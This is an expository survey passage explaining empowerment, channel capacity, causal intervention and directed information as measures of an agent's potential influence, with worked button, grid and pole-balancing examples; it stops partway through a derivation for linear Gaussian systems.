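# Empowerment and causal disentangling as measures of an agent's potential influence

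## Actions, observations and information: the background

An agent's potential influence is the range of effects it could have on its surroundings, whatever it actually does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Researchers have tried to make this idea precise in two main ways. The first, empowerment, is the number of bits of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses. The second identifies independently controllable factors, which are the aspects of the world that an agent can change one at a time.

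Counting the actions available to an agent fails as a general measure of its influence, because several actions can have the same result and a single action can have different results on different occasions. Suppose one room has a hundred buttons that do nothing, and another has two buttons, one of which lights a red lamp and the other a green lamp. A person has more influence in the second room, despite having fewer buttons to press. A button with a loose wire illustrates the second problem, since it may light its lamp on one press and not on the next. Counting actions can still be a useful starting point. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, point out that strategy in the board game Othello improved once players discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

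Even in the second room, the person might press the red button all day and never use the available choice of lamp. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Active Inference*, illustrate the difference between having options and using them with an example from football. A player in possession can send the ball in many directions, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one. Another preprint, *The Geometry of Empowerment* by Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), describes a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. At the peak, the hiker can choose among several trails. Staying there keeps the most options open, but the hiker has to walk down to use them. Empowerment in its original form measures the influence an agent could exercise, so the hiker's empowerment is highest at the peak.

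### The loop between an agent and its surroundings

The usual model is a perception-action loop that runs in discrete steps. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes one turn of the loop. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which includes everything that matters for what can happen next. The state produces an observation $o$ through the agent's sensors, and the agent combines this observation with its memory. The agent's policy $\pi$ then gives the probability of each possible action $a$. The action and the current state together determine the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and the loop starts again. In the second room, the agent observes the lamps but not the wiring behind the wall, which is also part of the state.

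The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ describes the last step of the loop. The model is called a Markov decision process if the agent can see the whole state, and a partially observable Markov decision process if it sees only part. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, and the horizon is the number of steps over which one counts an agent's influence.

Other agents fit into the same scheme. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a preprint, consider a human $h$ and a robot $r$ who act at the same moment, so that the next state depends on both actions. To isolate the human's influence, they average over what the robot's policy would do:

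$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

From the human's side, the robot is part of the environment. Changing the robot's policy can raise or lower the human's influence, even though the human's actions stay the same.

A policy can be anything, including pressing buttons at random. To get a particular kind of behaviour, designers use a reward, a number $r_t$ attached to what happens at step $t$. A designer might award 1 each time the green lamp lights and 0 otherwise. The standard aim is a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

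$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 after ten steps. Ji and colleagues rely on another interpretation of $\gamma$, in which the process stops at a random moment, continuing past each step with probability $\gamma$. The discount then sets how far ahead one looks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stopping point is nine steps away on average.

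Training on a reward means adjusting the numerical parameters of a policy, step by step, so that this sum goes up. One common method has the name REINFORCE, and *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) is among the papers that use it. The agent tries an action and the algorithm compares the reward with a baseline $b$, for instance the average reward. It then moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

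$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which makes the action more probable if the reward beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short. Take a policy that starts by pressing red and green equally often, with the reward for green and a baseline of 0.5. Each green press earns 0.5 above the baseline, so green becomes more likely. Each red press falls 0.5 below it, so red becomes less likely, which again favours green. The algorithm needs no diagram of the wiring. Nor does the reward have to come from a task: a designer can compute it from the agent's own dealings with the world, in which case it is an intrinsic reward. A measure of influence can play that part too, and whether the resulting behaviour is any good is a separate matter from whether the measure is sound.

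### Measuring information in bits

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 as a theory of communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks at it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey chapter, give the standard formulas, starting with

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none. If a person presses the hundred dead buttons at random, each press has an entropy of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits but no effect. So entropy in an agent's actions isn't evidence of influence either.

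Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, once another is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

Let $X$ be the button pressed and $Y$ the lamp that lights. If the two buttons work perfectly, the button pressed determines which lamp lights, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$. If a fault lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the outcome of each press is as uncertain as a toss of the biased coin, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0.469$ bits.

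Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

When the person presses each button in a pair half the time, the perfect pair yields $1 - 0 = 1$ bit and the faulty pair $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. The hundred dead buttons yield 0 bits, because nothing happens whichever one the person presses.

Each form of the equation subtracts a different loss. Chen and Prokopenko explain the losses with a robot on a grid with a box. If the robot can push the box but has no sensor for its position, some of what the robot does has no effect on its observations, and the loss appears in $H(X \mid Y)$. If it can see the box but cannot push it, its observations include something its actions cannot change, and the loss appears in $H(Y \mid X)$. Only what the robot can both change and sense counts towards the mutual information.

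Mutual information still depends on habit. Someone who presses red nine times in ten in the perfect room gets 0.469 bits, and someone who presses nothing but red gets 0, although the wiring is the same for both. Channel capacity takes the person's habits out of the calculation. A channel is a rule that gives the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each output for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

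$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The perfect pair of buttons has a capacity of 1 bit, the faulty pair 0.531 bits and the hundred dead buttons 0 bits. Ranking the three sets by capacity corrects the ranking by number of actions.

The input probabilities that maximise information need not be equal. If a button lights its lamp only half the times it is pressed, and a person may press it or leave it alone, pressing half the time yields 0.311 bits. Pressing two times in five yields 0.322 bits, which is the capacity. The capacity is the same however often the person actually presses, because the maximising probabilities are, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, a device for scoring the state and not a description of what the person will do. In Shannon's theory, the capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably get messages through a noisy channel over many uses, but there is no such guarantee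 for a single press of an unreliable button.

Wilson and colleagues work through a slightly richer case, a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the food is. Once in an arm, it is stuck and every action brings the same observation, so it has in effect one action and a capacity of $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. At the start, left and right are each equally likely to bring food or a shock, as far as the agent knows. They therefore count as one action and the cue as another, which gives a capacity of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. After visiting the cue, the agent can predict the outcomes of all three actions, and the capacity rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Randomness lowers capacity only when different actions can lead to the same outcome. Uncertainty about which arm holds the food merges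 left and right into one action, which lowers the capacity at the start by about 0.585 bits. The agent also cannot predict which way the cue will point, but this does not lower the capacity, because neither arm ever shows a pointer and the agent can always tell a visit to the cue from a visit to an arm.

### Why correlation is not influence

All these figures depend on having the right probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and estimates made by watching an agent act can be wrong. Suppose a third room also has a red and a green button. Every minute, a hidden timer picks a colour at random, shows it on a screen as a prompt, and lights the lamp of that colour at the same moment. The person always presses the button that matches the prompt. An observer who recorded only presses and lamps would find perfect agreement between them and a mutual information of 1 bit, even though pressing the buttons has no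 effect on the lamps.

The timer is a common cause of the press and the lamp. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, a preprint monograph, describe the same structure in its barest form: a variable $Z$ with two copies, $X$ and $Y$, which match perfectly although neither affects the other. The remedy comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defines causal effects by what would happen under an intervention. To intervene on $X$ is to cut it off from its usual causes and set it to a value $x$ from outside, leaving every other mechanism as it was. Pearl writes this as $do(X = x)$. In the third room the person could ignore the screen and toss a coin to decide which button to press. The lamps would go on following the timer, and the agreement would drop to chance. In symbols,

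$$p(y \mid do(X = x)) = p(y) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

whereas the observed $p(y \mid x)$ is 1 whenever the colours match.

Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric, and so cannot tell cause from effect, whereas capacity presupposes complete control over the input and therefore has a direction. That is right as far as the definition goes, but the maximisation cannot repair a bad channel. If one feeds the observed probabilities from the third room into the formula for capacity, the answer is 1 bit for a pair of dead buttons. The channel itself has to consist of interventional probabilities. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure of this kind in 2008 under the name of information flow, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out as follows (with the interventions in Pearl's notation):

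$$\Phi(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

Without the interventions, this flow is ordinary mutual information; with them, it is 0 for the third room. Maximizing the flow over $p(x)$ gives a causal channel capacity, which Salge and colleagues build on. They note that recorded data can replace interventions if one can rule out a common cause of action and outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action. An agent that chooses its actions by a private coin toss meets this condition, but one that reacts to what it sees may not.

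Statistics can also miss real influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) discusses two variables, $X$ and $Y$, that each take the other's previous value at every step. Transfer entropy, a popular statistic, measures how much the past of $X$ helps to predict $Y$ once the past of $Y$ is known. Here it is 0 bits, because $Y$'s value two steps back already predicts its current value. But that earlier value reached $Y$ through $X$, and setting $X$ by hand would change $Y$'s next value. By the paper's measure, the causal strength is 1 bit.

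### Representations and factors

Capacity measures how much influence an agent can have in total, but not which things it can influence. Describing those things requires some terms from machine learning. A representation is a list of numbers, called features, used in place of a raw observation such as a camera image. Ideally, it is much shorter than the original and keeps the important information.

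An encoder is the function, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into those features. It learns its parameters from data, and individual features may not mean anything to a human reader.

A factor of variation is an underlying way in which observations differ, such as the position of an object or whether a light is on. The learner never sees the factors directly. A photograph of the second room may contain a million pixels, but if only its two lamps ever change, two factors account for all the differences between photographs. A disentangled representation has a separate feature for each factor.

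Researchers had mostly looked for such representations in fixed collections of images. An agent that can act can also learn from interventions, which are useful here for the same reason as in the third room. Suppose two lamps are either both on or both off in each of a thousand photographs. The lamps might be one factor or two, and it is impossible to tell which from the photographs alone. Someone who can switch on one lamp without the other can tell that they are two factors.

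### Where the two approaches came from

Empowerment began at the University of Hertfordshire, where Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv published the idea in 2005. They wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism or robot without a designer having to write a new objective for each case. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account, all of which give more options to whoever has them. The second approach came out of research on representation learning in Montreal. In *Independently Controllable Features*, Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent could discover the factors behind its observations by working out what it can control. The first author was Emmanuel Bengio of McGill University, and the group included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and a collaborator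 in Lausanne. A longer paper, *Independently Controllable Factors*, followed that August. The Montreal group started from the question of how a neural network might learn features that correspond to real things, whereas the Hertfordshire group had asked how an organism survives on very little feedback.

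## Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent could bring about and notice

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from its actions, through the world, to what it later senses. A single action is often too little to show what an agent could do: leaving a locked room takes a key, a turn of the wrist and a push. Their definition therefore treats a whole sequence of $n$ actions as one input, and the observation after the last action as the output. This is $n$-step empowerment:

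$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,O_n).$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on complete action sequences. An agent with two actions and a horizon of three steps has eight sequences, and the formula treats each one as a single choice.

The value usually depends on where the agent starts. Holding the starting state $s$ fixed gives state-dependent empowerment,

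$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};\,O_n \mid s),$$

where $a_{1:n}$ is short for $a_1,\ldots,a_n$. Every state now has its own score, and one can draw a map of the places that leave an agent more influence or less.

An agent's next action normally depends on what it has just seen. The definition of empowerment removes this dependence, because a fixed habit of reacting would hide what the agent could have done instead. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind, its body. A random source picks the actions instead, like the coin toss in the room with the hidden timer, so the channel consists of interventional probabilities.

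The output is an observation because two effects count as different only if the agent can tell them apart. In the 2005 paper's example, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for someone who sees only the open page afterwards, but different results for someone who also watches the hands. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any consequence. The output can be a single sensor reading or the whole series of readings, and can also include the agent's memory. Many papers assume that the agent sees the complete state, and use the state in place of the observation in this formula.

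### Counting outcomes in a deterministic world

If each action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment reduces to a count, which Salge and colleagues derive as follows. Knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(O_n \mid A_{1:n}) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(O_n)$. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The maximisation can always achieve this by picking one sequence for each outcome and giving those sequences equal probability. With $N$ distinguishable outcomes,

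$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{N} = \log_2 N.$$

Take an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with a wall around the edge. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. A move into the wall leaves it in place. From the centre there are 4 cells at a distance of one step, 8 at two steps and $4k$ at $k$ steps, so within $n$ steps the agent can reach

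$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

cells, as long as the wall is out of range. Five steps give 61 cells and an empowerment of $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. From a corner the wall blocks most of the directions, leaving 21 cells and 4.39 bits. From the middle of a side the agent can reach 36 cells, or 5.17 bits.

As with the buttons, the maximising probabilities score the state and do not predict behaviour. In the corner, they give each of the 21 reachable cells, including the corner itself, the same chance. An agent that wanted more empowerment would compare the cells next to it. It could reach 26 cells (4.70 bits) from the neighbouring cell along the wall, so it would step there, and repeating the comparison would lead it towards the centre. The original paper described the maximising probabilities as those an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensors,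 which is true of an agent that wants to send itself a message but not of one deciding where to be.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes the first experiment of this kind. It used a maze, a grid of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them, and an agent with the same five actions and a position sensor. The paper reports the empowerment of every cell for four horizons.

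| Horizon | Least empowered cell | Most empowered cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits |

Converted back into counts, empowerment at five steps ranges from 11 reachable cells for the most cramped cell to 46 for the best. At ten steps, the best cell gives access to 85 of the 100. Cells with higher ten-step empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to all the others. This is useful because an agent can calculate a cell's empowerment from its immediate surroundings, but needs to know the whole maze to calculate the average distance.

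Salge and colleagues add that nobody has worked out in general when such a local number reflects the layout of the whole. It can't always do so, because the world just beyond the horizon may be quite different. The two maps can differ even in a maze. Klyubin and colleagues imagine adding a predator, and propose treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect. An agent that has been eaten then has 0 bits of empowerment, so the predator lowers the empowerment of the cells around it without changing the average distance between cells.

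### Finding the capacity of a noisy channel

With noise, one sequence can have several outcomes and different sequences can share them, so counting no longer works. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best input probabilities and improves the guess in rounds. Let $a$ stand for a complete action sequence and $p(a)$ for its current probability. Each round begins by working out how likely each outcome is overall:

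$$q(o) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(o \mid s,a).$$

The algorithm then scores every sequence by how far its own outcomes depart from this overall mixture:

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(o \mid s,a)}{q(o)}.$$

A sequence whose outcomes look just like the mixture scores 0. To finish the round, the algorithm multiplies each probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

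$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,2^{d(a')}}.$$

The average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, is the mutual information under the current guess. It rises towards the capacity, and the algorithm stops once the change between rounds is small enough.

For example, a room might have three buttons. One always lights a red lamp, one always lights a green lamp, and a faulty one lights either lamp with equal probability. If the agent starts by pressing each button with equal probability, each lamp lights half the time. The red and green buttons each score $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, and the faulty button scores 0 because its outcomes match the overall mixture. Multiplying each button's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ doubles the weight of the two reliable buttons and leaves the faulty one unchanged, so the weights are $2/3$, $2/3$ and $1/3$. Dividing by their sum, $5/3$, gives new probabilities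 of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The scores stay the same in every later round, so the faulty button's probability keeps shrinking.

| Rounds completed | Red button | Green button | Faulty button | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 bits |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 bits |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 bits |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 bits |

The information approaches 1 bit, reaching 0.9995 bits after ten rounds. This limit is the capacity of a room with only the two reliable buttons, so adding the faulty button does not increase an agent's influence. The starting guess has to give every action some probability, because multiplying a probability of zero always leaves it at zero.

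Giving all actions the same probability would avoid the search, but it can understate an agent's choice over outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under equal probabilities, the outcome is nearly always the same, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the maximisation gives half the probability to the one exceptional action. Adding more actions that lead to the same state as the 99 wouldn't change the capacity, because the agent would still have two outcomes to choose from.

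The same problem arises on the open grid, where the duplicates are less obvious. Of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five actions, 221 return an agent that starts in the centre to where it began, and only one takes it to the middle of the top edge. Giving every sequence equal probability would yield 5.07 bits instead of 5.93. Longer horizons can make the error worse. In another example by Jung and colleagues, an agent has two actions with distinct outcomes, but many longer sequences end in a state it cannot leave. They express the results as effective numbers of outcomes, so 1 bit becomes 2 outcomes and 0 bits becomes 1. As the horizon grows from one step to five, the number falls from 2 to 1.14 under equal probabilities, close to the value for an agent with no choice, but stays at 2 when calculated from the capacity.

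The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and at ten steps the agent on the grid has 9,765,625. Jung and colleagues adapted the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to continuous states, such as the angle of a joint, by randomly sampling outcomes. The computation in each round still grows with the square of the number of sequences, which is one reason later researchers have turned to neural networks to estimate empowerment.

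### Horizon, sensors and knowledge

An empowerment value means little without its horizon. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a room with walls one step away is as empowered as one in an open field. A very long horizon also removes differences. On the 11 by 11 grid, an agent can get from any cell to any other in 20 steps, so every cell scores $\log_2 121 \approx 6.92$ bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything from everywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another. Useful differences appear only at horizons in between, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose one. Alexander Turner, who has written on power-seeking in AI systems, objects that any fixed horizon is arbitrary.

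A longer horizon can also lower the effective number of outcomes, because the formula uses only the final observation. For one state in the example with the inescapable trap, the number is 1.71 at one step and 2.17 at two, then 2.10, 2.05 and 2.02 as the horizon lengthens further. It falls because more of the agent's action sequences end in the trap and some of the differences the agent made along the way have disappeared by the last step, even though the agent hasn't lost any ability.

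In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues measured how sensors affect empowerment in the earlier case of a robot and a box. They placed a box on an endless open grid and calculated five-step empowerment with the box fixed or movable, and with or without a sensor for its position. Without a box, the agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A fixed box obstructs the agent and lowers its empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent can sense the box. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. If it can do both, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach and distinguish about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Without the sensor, it could produce the same combinations but could not notice which one it had produced.

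Better sensors stop helping beyond a certain point. If the agent on the 11 by 11 grid could also sense every action it had taken, each of the 3,125 sequences would produce a different final sensor reading. Every cell would then have an empowerment of 11.61 bits, and the map would contain no information about the walls. Researchers comparing the empowerment of different states therefore have to choose the sensors as carefully as the horizon.

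Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows, as it did in the maze with the cue. Suppose one of a hundred buttons lights a lamp and the other 99 do nothing. Someone who knows which button works has 1 bit of empowerment, as in the example with 100 actions. For someone who has no idea, each button has a one in a hundred chance of lighting the lamp, so all the buttons count as one action and empowerment is 0 bits.

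Klyubin and colleagues use the word context for whatever the agent knows about the state before it acts. Contextual empowerment is the capacity in each context, averaged over how often the contexts occur:

$$\mathfrak{E}(K) = \sum_k p(k)\,\mathfrak{E}(k).$$

Learning more never lowers this average, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Salge and colleagues express this as a chain of inequalities. Let $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$ be the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about the state, and $\mathfrak{E}(S)$ the average for one that knows it completely. Then

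$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(S).$$

With the hundred buttons, the two ends of the chain are 0 bits and 1 bit. To reach the upper end, the agent only needs to know which button works, not the full state. Knowing the colour of the walls, for example, would add nothing. The smallest context that reaches the upper end therefore picks out the features of the world that affect what the agent's actions do. An agent could in principle discover these features from its own experience.

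All this assumes the probabilities are right. An agent has to calculate its empowerment from its own model of the world, so a bad model may lead it to overrate a place where it can do very little.

### Acting with and without feedback

The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, the agent can change its plans as it goes. The researchers who proposed the original definition knew that feedback could be included, but it makes the calculations harder.

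How much this omits depends on what the agent can react to. Suppose the room with the hundred buttons also has a screen. A machine first picks a button at random, wires it to the lamp so that it is live, and shows its number on the screen. The person then presses a button. If the person has to choose the button in advance and the lamp is the only output, empowerment is 0 bits, for the same reason as before. If the output also includes the screen, choosing in advance gives at most 0.08 bits, because the chosen button will rarely be the live one. A person who reads the screen first can choose whether to light the lamp, which gives 1 bit.

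Ordinary mutual information gives the wrong score for this last case. If the person always presses the button whose number is on the screen, the mutual information between actions and observations is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. But the person has no influence on the numbers, and the lamp lights every time, so all 6.64 bits flow from the machine to the person.

Directed information counts only the flow from actions to observations. James Massey introduced the modern definition in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko on communication in both directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give it as

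$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

At each step $i$, the formula adds the information that the actions so far carry about the new observation, beyond what the earlier observations carried. For the person who always presses the number on the screen, the sum is 0 bits, because the first action comes before the screen shows anything and doesn't affect it, and by the second step the outcome is certain. For a person who reads the number but presses the right button only half the time, the sum is 1 bit.

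The flow in the opposite direction has its own sum, and together the two make up the ordinary mutual information:

$$I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\,A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

Directed information is therefore never larger than mutual information, and the two are equal when the agent acts without feedback. Abel and colleagues call the flow in the other direction, from observations to actions, the agent's plasticity. It measures how far the agent's observations shape what it does, and it is also the environment's empowerment over the agent. They prove that more plasticity can mean less empowerment for the agent. The person who obeys the screen every time is an extreme case, with 6.64 bits of plasticity and no influence.

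Capdepuy proposed using directed information for closed-loop empowerment in 2010. The definition keeps the form of a maximum, but now the maximum runs over policies that can react to everything the agent has seen so far:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{closed}}_n(s) = \max_{\text{policies}} I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n} \mid s).$$

Tsur and colleagues describe the same kind of maximisation in engineering, where it gives the capacity of communication channels with feedback and memory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use closed-loop empowerment for a person working with a robot, and show that it is never smaller than open-loop empowerment. This is because an agent can follow a policy that ignores its observations, so the available policies include every fixed sequence of actions, and because the series of observations includes the final one.

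Their version also measures a different output, the whole trajectory instead of the final cell. In a deterministic world, the capacity is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the 11 by 11 grid, there are 3,125 trajectories from the centre (11.61 bits) and 751 from a corner (9.55 bits). The centre still has the higher value, but both figures are far above 5.93 and 4.39 bits because two routes to the same cell now count as different outcomes. Feedback doesn't contribute to the increase, since an agent in a predictable world learns nothing from watching. An open-loop figure from one paper can therefore be safely compared with a closed-loop figure from another only if both use the same output.

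In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that closing the loop would make little difference in most scenarios and take much more computation. It makes a very large difference in the room with the screen, but that example is artificial. A more natural place to look for a difference is a noisy environment where an agent constantly has to correct its course. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin, Salge and Polani report that process empowerment, their version of empowerment that takes feedback into account, handles noise better in delicate situations. They also describe "empowerment cushioning", which adapts a solution to a deterministic problem for a noisy version in which an adversary may occasionally interfere.

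### Three hypotheses and the early evidence

Salge and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses behind the research about why empowerment might matter to a living creature or a useful machine. They concede that the evidence is not conclusive for any of them.

According to the behavioural hypothesis, evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment whenever they have no more specific goal. Feedback from natural selection is sparse, because an animal can't learn from a fatal mistake. A general preference for keeping options open could guide the animal in situations evolution has not prepared it for. Salge and colleagues mention the stronger claim that organisms actually compute their empowerment, but do not put it forward for biology. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a study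 of a control task in which participants associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. This fits the hypothesis but is weak support for it, since hardly any theory of motivation would predict the opposite.

The evolutionary hypothesis is that natural selection tends to increase the empowerment that organisms get from their bodies. For example, eyes take energy to grow and maintain, and they give fish living in permanent darkness no information about their own actions, so one would expect the eyes to degenerate over generations. Salge and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis directly by evolving simulated organisms for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises.

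The best-known experiment used empowerment itself as the measure of fitness. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, whose strength fell with the square of the distance. The agent could stay or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it and reported which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary search added and removed detectors to find the layout with the highest four-step empowerment, less a small penalty for each detector. For agents starting up to 11 cells from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs that gave a rough position. From 12 cells onwards, they were thin arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Nobody had programmed this switch. The experiment shows that selection for empowerment can produce sensible sensors, but not that selection for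 survival produces empowerment.

The AI hypothesis is that empowerment can motivate machines without a set task and still lead to behaviour that is useful for many tasks. Its standard demonstration is pole balancing, an old exercise in control engineering. A controller pushes a cart back and forth along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. A designer usually specifies this goal, but Klyubin and colleagues gave the controller no goal beyond empowerment. At each step it could push left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and they calculated empowerment over ten pushes of 0.06 seconds each, which makes 1,024 possible sequences. The output was the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 ranges.

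For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment was highest in the upright position. It fell to zero beyond a critical angle, where the pole would drop whatever the controller did. The controller chose whichever of the two pushes led to the state with the higher expected empowerment. It balanced the pole, although it never looked more than eleven steps ahead and had no instruction to keep the pole upright.

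A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical has up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright pole, because its speed brings slightly more final angles within reach. An experimenter can set up such a state by hand, but the controller cannot reach and hold it with its own pushes, so in practice it ends up balancing the pole. The result also depends partly on the choice of sensor. The output included the pole's angle but not the cart's position, so the designers had chosen which outcomes counted, though not how the controller should act.

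Jung and colleagues found something similar in a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, which can pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop the passenger at another. Its moves went wrong 20% of the time. Three-step empowerment, calculated without any reward for deliveries, was higher around the waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was on board, because the taxi had an additional way to change the world there. The taxi has to visit both places to make a delivery.

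In both the pole and taxi examples, the states people want happen to offer many options. Salge and colleagues say the method is clearly unsuitable when a goal state has little empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek it out. On the open grid, for example, an agent that needed to recharge its battery in a corner would head for the centre, unless its horizon was long enough to include the moment when the battery ran out.

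## Estimating empowerment when outcomes cannot be counted

The calculations so far listed every action sequence and outcome. With a horizon of twenty steps, the agent on the open grid would have about 95 trillion sequences. Outcomes can also be too numerous to list. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{30}$. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) complained in *Efficient Empowerment* that researchers still had only a brute-force algorithm, which confined empowerment to simple simulations.

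Counting can also give the wrong answer when the list is short. In a continuous world without noise, two pushes of slightly different strength move an object to slightly different places. Counting these as separate outcomes gives nearly every state the same maximal score. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, point out that sorting outcomes into bins avoids this, but that arbitrary bins distort the result and an accurate result needs a great many bins. Text has a similar problem, since "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but would be counted as two outcomes if each distinct sentence counted as one.

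Researchers have either simplified their model of the world enough to calculate the capacity with a formula, or trained a neural network to estimate mutual information from samples.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The simplified world of Salge and colleagues has the form

$$S = TA + Z.$$

Here $A$ is a list of action values, such as the forces a motor applies over the next few steps, and $S$ is what the agent then senses. The matrix $T$ converts actions into sensor values, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension. Without noise the capacity would be infinite, because the agent could tell any two actions apart. It would also be infinite if actions could be arbitrarily large, so their average squared size, called the power, is limited to $P$.

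With a single action value $a$, the sensor reads $ga + z$, where $g$ is the gain. If $a$ is Gaussian with variance $P$, the reading has variance $1 + g^2P$. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$, so the mutual information is

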